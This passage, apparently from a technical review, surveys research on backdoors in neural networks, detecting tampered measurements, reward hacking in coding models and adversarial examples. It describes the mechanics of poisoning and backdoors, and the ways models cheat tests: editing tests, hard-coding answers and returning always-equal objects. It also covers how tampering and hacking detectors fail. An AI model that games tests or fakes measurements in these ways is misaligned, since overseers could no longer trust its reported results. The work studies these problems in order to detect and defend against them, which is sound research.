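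But the new backdoors partly overwrite the old one. Lin and colleagues explain that the old trigger starts to produce the new response, and that similar responses make the final-layer activations more alike. They also add a term to the training objective that makes the new triggers' representations more alike. In a middle layer, the triggers still followed different paths. The old backdoor depended most heavily on layer 18 before the new ones were added, and on layer 4, like the new ones, afterwards. The intervention is a clever defence, but it largely creates the shared pathway, so the pathway is poor evidence that the backdoors had a common trace to begin with.

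*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies attention heads, the components that move information between words. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), the researchers disable one head at a time, measure how much the backdoor weakens, and combine the important heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding the vector strengthens the backdoor behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. Bouger and colleagues report that disabling about 3% of the heads can suppress a backdoor. Having so few components to adjust makes an individual backdoor easier to control, but the vector would count as a common signature only if it also controlled backdoors with different purposes.

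### Ordinary parts put to a new use

Much of each backdoor that researchers have traced in detail consists of components the model also uses on ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. The attention heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both sets, ranges from 0.18 to 0.43. If each set had ten heads, they would share three to six.

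The French and German backdoors share some trigger heads, which hints at a common way of processing triggers. But both backdoors change the language, so the shared heads could just as well be there for that task. Similarly, a jailbreak trigger might use the components that recognise harmless requests. Each backdoor would then resemble the normal behaviour it imitates more than it resembles other backdoors, as we would expect if a trigger is just another strong feature.

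*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the same family of models and separates features that detect the trigger, features that carry the information forward, and features that change the output. A feature can detect the trigger very reliably without controlling the behaviour. Two backdoors could therefore share a trace at one stage and differ at another. Iwahana and colleagues found that similarity rises in the later layers, which suggests that backdoors share a trace mostly near the output.

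### Common departures and memorised triggers

Some evidence suggests that different triggers cause a similar departure from a model's normal processing. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measures how similar attention heads are when a model generates text. Triggers made the heads more alike in all three attacks tested. The 99th percentile of similarity rose from 0.915 to 0.992 for inserted words, from 0.885 to 0.972 for a sentence-structure trigger, and from 0.930 to 0.995 for the third attack. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) studied language models that encode text instead of generating it, and found that the trigger word dominates the words around it in both attention and gradients.

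Both results fit a simple explanation in which one part of the prompt determines the answer, so the model stops taking the rest into account. The same could happen with a harmless prompt that contains one decisive instruction, such as a request to reply in French. A backdoor triggered by the overall meaning of a prompt may have no dominant word.

Another proposed common trace is memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) starts from the idea that a model memorises its poisoned training examples, so text generated without a prompt should sometimes reveal the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. A trigger without fixed wording is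 a hard case for this method, which may do better with a nonsense string. Memorisation can't link backdoors to adversarial inputs, because an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation after training, so the model has had no chance to memorise it.

### A planted trigger beside an adversarial suffix

Iwahana and colleagues also compared a backdoor directly with an adversarial input in the same network. They created the adversarial input with greedy coordinate gradient, which searches for a suffix that makes a model answer a harmful request without changing its weights. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with two backdoors, they found 16 requests for which both triggers and the suffix produced closely matching answers. The two triggers changed the activations in directions more similar to each other than to the suffix's, especially in the middle and later layers.

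A model can therefore give the same answer through different mechanisms, even when the attacker's goal is the same. But this comparison made the two backdoors likely to look alike, because both triggers were inserted strings planted in the same training run. A Shakespearean trigger would have been more revealing to compare with the suffix. If its effect were no closer to a nonsense string's than the suffix's was, the distinction between backdoors and adversarial inputs would seem much less important than the task they share.

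## Experiments on tampered measurements

In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran the first experiments on ARC's ideas about tampering. Roger and colleagues hoped that a model would have to work out what really happened to predict measurements well. If so, a detector might find that information in the model's activations even when every measurement indicates success.

### Four datasets of real and fake successes

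Each of the benchmark's four datasets pairs a trusted set of easy cases with an untrusted set of harder ones, where the measurements are sometimes misleading. Detector builders see the measurements in both sets but know the truth only in the trusted one. The detector must tell fake positives from real ones in the untrusted set.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
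| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after the program runs? | Shine, hardness and text description of the vault's contents | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and two overwritten functions satisfy the checks |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records and prepares fake voices for the phone |
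| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference, which the rewriter adds if the condition holds | The condition fails, but other conditions on the list add similar things |
| Function correctness | Does a function do what its description asks? | Five to ten test cases | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

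OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories and determined both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so "truth" in that dataset means GPT-4's judgment.

The untrusted sets contain many examples that differ from the trusted ones but involve no tampering. Trusted vault programs combine actions from 29 easy templates, while untrusted ones also draw on 76 harder templates, many of which can leave the diamond untouched. Trusted stories use very simple English. In the untrusted stories, the AI often earns its money by hacking, identity theft or forgery, which sounds like tampering even when the auditor's findings are accurate. These differences make the benchmark a stricter test than most of the backdoor experiments, which compared triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger.

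### Tampering as part of the training data

Before building a detector, Roger and colleagues fine-tune a language model for each dataset to predict each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. The models range from 350 million parameters for the diamonds to 7 billion for the text properties. On untrusted cases, the models' predictions reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for diamonds, just over 0.9 for stories, and 0.75 to 0.84 for the other two datasets.

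The training data for this step includes fake positives: 2,000 of the 25,000 programs in the diamond dataset, and between 2% and 13% of the examples in the others. The model is therefore trained on many examples where tampered checks pass. A backdoor also comes from training, but it is usually one rule tied to a single trigger, which may rarely appear. The tampering in the vault programs takes thousands of forms, and the model has to keep track of what each program does. There is no obvious reason for its activations to look unusual when it does this. Fake positives may be unusual compared with the trusted set, but they are not unusual given what the model learned to do.

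### How the detectors work

In the trusted programs, "the diamond is safe" and "all the checks pass" are always true together, so a detector that learns either one fits the trusted data perfectly. The simple baselines don't address this problem. One fine-tunes a model on trusted cases only, much like a standard defence against backdoors. Another uses the prediction model's confidence, which might be lower for fakes. The remaining techniques each add something that might lead the detector to learn whether the diamond is safe rather than whether the checks pass. Most of them do this with a probe, a linear classifier on the prediction model's activations.

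Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed tampering attempts. If two checks report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones, using 3,000 mixed and 5,000 trusted programs in the diamond data. They exclude all other untrusted cases from training, then apply the probe to cases where all the checks pass. This is a form of detector transfer from failed to successful tampering, but within one kind of anomaly.

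Dirtiness probing bears most directly on the idea of a common departure from normal. It trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, without labels for which untrusted ones are real. In the diamond data, 8,000 of the 10,000 untrusted positives are real. Roger and colleagues hope the fakes will still get more extreme scores because they are stranger. For example, an honest untrusted program may contain an unfamiliar loop or class, while a tampered one may contain those as well as an overwritten function.

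An ideal probe of this kind would rank each input $x$ by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{untrusted positive})}{p(x \mid \text{trusted positive})}.$$

Le Lan and Dinh recommended this kind of ratio, but here the untrusted set provides real anomalies, mixed with harmless examples, so nobody has to guess what anomalies look like. The ratio is not guaranteed to be higher for fakes, though, because an honest success that is unusual for some other reason could score just as high.

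Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, tries to remove the wrong answer from the activations before the probe can learn it. The researchers take the average activations $z$ of untrusted cases where all the measurements are positive, subtract the average for the other untrusted cases, and call the difference $d$. They then remove that direction:

$$\pi(z) = z - \langle z, n\rangle\, n, \qquad n = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

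Finally, they train a probe on trusted cases only, to predict from what is left whether all the measurements are positive.

To see how this could work, suppose there are only two activations, one for "all checks pass" and one for "the diamond is there". Real positives lie at (1, 1), fakes at (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0). If four in five untrusted positives are real, their average is (1, 0.8), so $d$ is (1, 0.8). Removing $d$ leaves only each point's position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 1). Apart from a constant factor, real positives are then at 0.2, negatives at 0 and fakes at −0.8. A probe trained on the trusted cases learns to give higher positions a higher score for the diamond being there, so it gives fakes the lowest scores.

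If only one untrusted positive in 100 were fake, the real positives would be at 0.01 instead of 0.2, and the probe would have almost nothing to learn from. This fits the diamond data, where PACE beat the other techniques only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model is still trained on all the data to predict each measurement separately, but it is trained to predict whether all measurements are positive only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases where at least one measurement is negative. This leaves out every untrusted case where all measurements are positive, whether the positives are real or caused by tampering. Leaving these cases out is meant to weaken the link between signs of tampering and the combined prediction, while the trusted cases preserve the link between the diamond and that prediction.

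### How well fake successes stand out

| Technique | Diamond | Stories | Text properties | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best technique, but far from perfect | Clearly better than the baselines | No better than the simplest baselines |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines | No better than the simplest baselines |
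| PACE | About 0.90 | Better than the baselines | No clear gain | No better than the simplest baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No gain | No better than the simplest baselines |

Dirtiness probing worked as hoped on the diamond data. Its AUROC of 0.91 means that the probe usually scored fakes as stranger than real successes from the same untrusted set, so it detected more than unfamiliarity. This is the best evidence so far that tampering can differ from normal in a way that harmless novelty doesn't.

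But the validation set leaves out some of the most confusing honest programs. Roger and colleagues removed every case in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have passed without it, for example because somebody had left a shiny decoy nearby. They excluded these cases because it isn't clear how a detector should score them. The cases make up half of the generated data, and a detector in real use would have to handle them.

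The paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement remains. Roger and colleagues use a probe trained on the true labels as a ceiling. In the results section they write that no technique comes close to this ceiling on the diamond data, but in a summary table they list four techniques as coming close. The best technique has an AUROC of 0.93, and no AUROC can exceed 1, so it is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. Even a gap this small can make a large difference in practice. Roger and colleagues tried setting an alarm to let through about 5% of fake positives, and with the evidence probe it let through 3.8%. If the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that lets through 3.8% of fakes would also reject about 38% of real positives, compared with about 6% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99. The description in the results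 section is therefore the better one, and it agrees with Roger and colleagues' later summary of the work.

It is also unclear what the probes respond to. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and common words with arbitrary letters, the results barely changed, so the detectors evidently don't need the model's prior knowledge of Python. They may rely on statistical patterns in programs made from templates. If so, the patterns can't be too specific to individual templates, because the techniques did about as well on programs that used tampering methods absent from the training data.

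Exclusion fine-tuning has a similar problem. A simpler version, which stops training on untrusted successes, scored 0.90, against 0.89 for the full technique. Roger and colleagues conclude that fading links probably don't explain why the full technique works.

### Stories that fool the detector in the wrong direction

On the generated stories, probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked the fake success as more genuine than the real one. According to Roger and colleagues, some feature that separates real from fake successes must be correlated in the opposite direction from what probes naturally learn on the trusted set. They don't identify the feature, but it may be the quality of the AI's plan. The prompts for trusted stories vary the plan's quality, and better plans presumably make more money. A deception counts as a fake positive only if it fools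 all three of the auditor's checks, which takes a very thorough plan. A probe that learned to associate thorough plans with success would therefore score the fakes higher.

The probe trained on true labels was almost perfect on the stories, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the techniques missed too much of it. Several variants of the dataset help explain why. In an easier version, honest AIs seldom make money in ways that sound like tampering, outsiders don't interfere, and the trusted stories are more varied. Both the evidence probe and the dirtiness probe solved that version completely. Because it combined all these changes, we can't tell which mattered most, but the result suggests that dirtiness probing works best when harmless cases aren't strange in the same way as tampering.

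Another variant adds a note to each story revealing whether the auditor will find inconsistent measurements or other evidence of tampering. The evidence probe fails here because it learns to recognise stories in which the auditor finds evidence, and successful tampering leaves none. Training the whole model to detect evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the prediction model, still reached 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

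### Why the methods fail on functions

None of the techniques beat the simplest baselines on function correctness, partly because the models were bad at the task. They predicted test results poorly, and even training on the true labels gave weak results, so a detector had less to find.

The dataset also may not contain tampering in the relevant sense. A function that returns double its first argument passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 because it returns 2 and 4. A model can predict this by following the lines of code that each test runs, without working out whether the function adds its arguments. It would handle a correct function in the same way. On ARC's account, the fake positive would not be a mechanistic anomaly, since the tests pass for the usual reason. Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as something too coordinated to happen by chance, and a lucky choice of test cases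 doesn't meet that definition.

An innocent bug often makes a function pass some tests and fail others, so mixed results are not a sign of tampering here either. Measurements of the text properties can also disagree without tampering, by chance. Disagreement is strong evidence of tampering only in the vault programs and the stories.

Roger and colleagues list this kind of evidence as one of two structural features that might make tampering easier to detect than other hidden facts. The other is ARC's point that tampered measurements agree for a different reason than honest ones. A single video can provide both features, because it records more than one yes-or-no fact. The diamond and story datasets have both features. The techniques did best on the diamonds, and the probes also helped on the stories. But the models also predicted measurements most accurately on these two datasets, so the results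 support the structural argument less strongly than they seem to.

### The nearest relatives of tampering

Roger and colleagues also compare detecting tampering with older problems. Input anomaly detection looks for rare inputs, so it would also flag inputs that are new but harmless. Research on spurious correlations deals with models that learn a shortcut instead of the truth, but those researchers usually have some labelled cases in which the two disagree, and someone looking for tampering has none.

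Filtering backdoored examples out of training data is closer to detecting tampered measurements, since it also means finding a few bad cases among many. But each example usually has one label instead of several measurements. Defenders also have either no trusted set or one drawn from the same distribution as the clean data, so they encounter much less data that is new but harmless. The results confirm that this difference matters. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but on the stories the corresponding baselines failed or ranked cases the wrong way round.

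Follow-up work has mostly treated tampering as a problem of ambiguous labels, closer to learning from imperfect supervision than to an attack on a network. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a 2023 post by the same team, relates it to training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a shortcut and the truth agree on every labelled example, as the checks and the diamond do in the trusted programs, and uses the tampering benchmark as one of its tests.

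Erik Jenner acknowledges that real tampering may come with extra structure, such as failed attempts, that researchers would want to use but that one general method for all anomalies might ignore. The benchmark supports this, since the technique that relies on failed attempts did best on three of the four datasets. However, dirtiness probing came within 0.02 of it on the diamonds dataset without using failed attempts.

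### Models that learn to cheat on tests

The models in the benchmark only predict the effects of tampering, and Roger and colleagues wanted later work to study models that do the tampering themselves. By 2026, several groups had found signs of reward hacking in the activations of such models, mostly in programming tasks where a model can pass the tests without solving the problem.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the clearest case of a model learning to hack without being shown how. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing tests that had three loopholes. The model saw the programming problems but not the tests or a list of loopholes. It still discovered tricks such as returning an object that Python treats as equal to any answer. Sustained hacking began around step 164, and the share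 of hacked solutions eventually reached about 65%.

At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished solutions and recorded its activations just before it assessed them. They looked for directions that encode three things: whether a solution is correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone could exploit the difference. The directions had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. On types of exploit left out of the fitting, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81, so the directions transfer at least partly between different ways of cheating. The three signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, all before sustained hacking began.

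Removing the three directions cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and barely affected coding accuracy. But the directions seem to reflect knowledge about the tests rather than anomalous processing, and a model can use that knowledge honestly or dishonestly. Beigi and colleagues could also read the directions on examples that weren't hacks, and removing them reduced partly honest solutions too. When the researchers changed the reward to a complete set of tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, yet the model's answers to direct questions revealed as much about the loopholes as before.

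*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores under easier conditions. The model, Qwen3-8B, took shortcuts because its instructions allowed them. One prompt told it to make the program print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. Under a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The researchers trained classifiers on more than 133,000 labelled attempts to recognise edited tests, hard-coded answers and similar tricks as the model wrote code. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.997 in distinguishing honest from dishonest attempts at the same problem.

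This is ordinary supervised detection, and much of what it detects is visible in the code. In the setting where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of shortcuts involved editing them. Activations recorded while a model rewrites a test will reflect the rewriting, even if they contain no further sign that something is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues share an idea with the tampering benchmark in that they label failed shortcuts as shortcuts, because deleting one test is the same behaviour whether or not another test still catches the bug. They also trained the model against the detector. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate. The 2023 benchmark used fixed datasets, which left open whether a detector would stay accurate under such training. This result answers that question, at least for one model and one type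 of task.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features to tell the copies apart. The classifiers also worked on copies whose training mixed the two kinds of data. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 against GPT-4o's labels of which answers were hacks.

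The labels record which copy of the model produced an answer, not whether that answer was a hack, so the classifiers may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning data. The signal was also strongest early in the written reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, but grew towards the end in Qwen2.5-7B. Even a shared signature that covered only reward hacking, and not backdoors, would have to allow for such differences.

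None of these three studies was designed to compare the trace of reward hacking with that of a backdoor. The comparison looks feasible because the model in *HACKTRACE*, Qwen3-8B, is also one of the models in which Mahmoud and colleagues found features that recur across backdoors. Researchers could check whether those features respond when the model deletes a failing test, and whether a classifier trained on deleted tests responds to a planted trigger. They would also need to include honest edits to test files, because a match might otherwise mean only that both cases involve an unusual instruction or an unusual piece of code.

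## How adversarial inputs differ from backdoors in their causes

A backdoor adds a new mechanism to the network, whereas an adversarial input must use an existing one. Whether that existing mechanism counts as abnormal depends on why the adversarial perturbation works, which researchers still disagree about.

### Fragile features in everyday use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations exploit features the network also relies on for ordinary images. For them, a feature is a function $\phi$ that gives an image $x$ a score for each class. It is useful if $\phi_y(x)$, the score for the correct class $y$, is high on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays high even when an attacker adds the worst possible small perturbation $\delta$ to every image:

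$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_y(x)\right]\ge\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,\phi_y(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a texture might be common in pictures of gibbons but so faint that tiny changes to the pixels can add or remove it. People don't notice the texture, but a network trained only for accuracy can learn to use it because it helps identify gibbons.

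The main evidence comes from training on images that look mislabelled. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image so that a network assigned it to the next class in the list, then labelled it as that class, so every cat was labelled "deer". A new network trained only on these images classified 33.4% of ordinary test images correctly. Random guessing would score 10%, and a network that had learned from the visible content would call every cat a deer and score close to zero. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about deer. When they chose the target classes at random instead, the new network scored 62.0%.

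If the panda image works this way, real gibbons also activate the features that lead to "gibbon". Only the combination is odd, because the image has a gibbon's fragile features and a panda's robust ones. A detector that checks features one at a time would miss it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

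*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, arguing that if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Which features are fragile also depends on the network, not just the data. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Under attack, that network still classified 61.6% of images correctly, but an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images classified only 2.0% correctly. Most of the successful attacks used fragile features, which had apparently come back during training.

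### Errors peculiar to one network

Other adversarial inputs seem to involve no useful feature. To find them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. A perturbation should affect these networks too if it changes real features, but not if it depends on a quirk in one network's weights. Each perturbation is scored by how much it changes the four networks' average output, from 0 for no change to about 1 for a change as large as the difference between real images of the two classes. They call the low-scoring cases adversarial bugs, and the table uses a cutoff of 0.10. A perturbation size of 8/255 means that each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

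| Perturbation size | Images still classified correctly | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Successful weak attacks are therefore mostly bugs, while strong ones almost always use features. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two types lie on a continuum.

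Bugs are easy to disrupt with random cropping, rotation and colour changes. After these changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images designed not to fool the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A network trained on these images, with every cat again labelled "deer", had a test accuracy of 7.8%, so the perturbations contained little or no usable information about the classes.

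A bug is more plausibly an abnormal mechanism than a fragile feature is, since nothing the network learned about gibbons explains the answer. But a bug depends on one particular set of weights, so we expect its internal trace to differ even between networks of the same design. Instability under small changes could be a signature of bugs, but it would be a poor signature of backdoors, because an attacker has good reason to plant a trigger that works reliably.

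### Interference between features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than a layer has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

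$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

This sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But if the "gibbon" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the gibbon reading, as much as a real gibbon feature of strength 1 would.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In small networks with more classes than dimensions, they calculated the best perturbation from the feature directions alone, and a standard attack found nearly the same one, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.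 Interference also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. These transferred attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the features lay at arbitrary angles in each network, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the features into the same arrangement.

The results for image classifiers are less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers just before the classification step. An attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89. When it had ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

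On this account, an adversarial input should weakly activate many unrelated features in a combination that natural images never produce. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for extra features in ResNet18, a common image classifier. At the last layer they examined, a clean image activated 126 features on average. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds a perturbation in many small steps, raised this to 351, but the one-step method behind the panda image raised it only to 128. At an early layer, both attacks raised the count from 33 to 42.

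So the trace varies greatly even between two ways of making an adversarial input. Gorton and Lewis also didn't count features on harmless unfamiliar photographs, which might activate extra features too. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. That may be one reason EleutherAI's detectors missed adversarial examples in robust vision models.

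### What planting a backdoor adds

A network trained on clean data should ignore a checkerboard trigger, but a perturbation that exploits fragile features should fool that network as well.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) lists further differences between cryptographic backdoors and natural adversarial examples. An attacker can add such a backdoor even if honest training would have produced a network with no adversarial examples. Only someone with the secret key can use the backdoor, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor can also work with a far smaller change to the input, which for $d$ dimensions grows roughly as $d^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples. With a million dimensions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 4 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant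 factors.

### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. In networks trained on the altered set, adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted the prediction towards "cat". But an unaltered collection of photographs could easily include many cats in hats, so the data alone can't show that the hats are an attack.

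Some image features work like backdoor triggers in networks that were never poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". The attacker changes only the input, as in an adversarial attack.

Every defence therefore has to assume something. Methods such as spectral signatures assume that poisoned images stand apart in the activations, and an attacker who knows this can prevent it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The output here measures how strongly the network favours the label given in the training data. The strength of the feature is the effect of one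 more example:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A successful backdoor must raise this output from low to high as poisoned images are added, so the backdoor's strength must be large at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways, changing between 1.5% and 10% of the images. For each poisoned version, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets and estimated how much each training image affected the networks' answers on every other image. In seven of the eight cases, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

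In the eighth, the AUROC was only 0.609. Half of the poisoned images were already enough for the attack to work fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. According to the argument, the strength must be large at some subset size, but the method measures it at only one. Using smaller subsets, which contain fewer poisoned images, raised the AUROC to 0.993.

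These figures depend on knowing which images were poisoned. A search without that knowledge reached 0.744 to 0.955. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining restored accuracy on triggered images from as low as 10.67% to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases.

This argument applies to a defender who has only the training data. A trusted set supplies the missing assumption. The hats are then abnormal because they are absent from the trusted pictures, and the network need not contain any special mark. The contrast with adversarial inputs also becomes weaker. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, both attacks exploit features that predict a label in the training data, and the difference is that an attacker put the backdoor feature there.

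### Adversarial attacks that find the trigger

Once a network has a backdoor, adversarial perturbations can also push images toward the backdoor's target label. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to produce any wrong label. In a clean network, each of the nine possible wrong labels appeared about 11% of the time. In networks with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, more than 40% of the perturbed images received the backdoor's target label, whichever class that was.

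A linear classifier shows why. Suppose training on a trigger pattern $P$ adds a multiple of it, $cP$, to the weights for the target class. The attacker does best to perturb the image in the direction

$$w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{correct}}+cP,$$

where the $w$'s are the two classes' weights before poisoning. If the original difference has length 1 and is at right angles to $P$, and $cP$ has length 2, the perturbation has a cosine similarity of $2/\sqrt{5}\approx 0.89$ with the trigger. The attacker has largely reconstructed the trigger without knowing that it exists. Mu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this overlap for linear classifiers.

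Mu and colleagues also compared activations just before the final layer. Triggered images were closer to the backdoored network's adversarial images than to the clean network's, by 29% to 67% for the four backdoors with legible results. They infer that triggers and perturbations activate the same neurons. But activations this late mostly reflect the network's answer, and the backdoored network gave many of the adversarial images the same answer as the triggered ones. Genuine pictures of the target class were also close to both. In Keenan and colleagues' map of another backdoored classifier, adversarial and backdoored images formed separate groups.

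Experiments that remove the backdoor provide better evidence. Mu and colleagues trained each backdoored network to give the correct labels for its own adversarial images, then trained it further on clean images. The warping backdoor's success rate fell from 99.50% to 0.46%, compared with 12.80% after ordinary further training. The success rate fell to 1.39% or less for all five backdoors tested on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images evidently activated enough of the backdoor's internal pathway for the training to disable it.

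This link is real, but the backdoor creates it. The clean network's adversarial images showed no preference for the target class, so this result gives no reason to expect a common signature in networks without a backdoor. Defenders can also create the link on purpose. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a method that plants a "trapdoor" in a network. Adversarial attacks then tend to produce inputs whose activations resemble those of the trapdoor, which makes the inputs easier to detect.

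### When resisting one attack helps the other

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested whether protection against adversarial inputs also protects against backdoors. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from correctly labeled images that an attack has just perturbed. They also added a small trigger to 5% of the training images, all of which already belonged to the target class. MNIST in the table is a set of handwritten digits.

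| Dataset | Correct on adversarial images, ordinary training | Correct on adversarial images, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the networks much better at resisting perturbations and much worse at resisting the trigger. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, and that a bold trigger is one. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), this change of features is a more illuminating way to present the finding than a trade-off. The poisoned images had correct labels, so an ordinary network could classify them by their fragile features without learning the trigger. Adversarial training discourages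 the use of those features, which presumably makes the trigger more useful. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the success rate of a much fainter trigger, which removed the blue from a small patch, also rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

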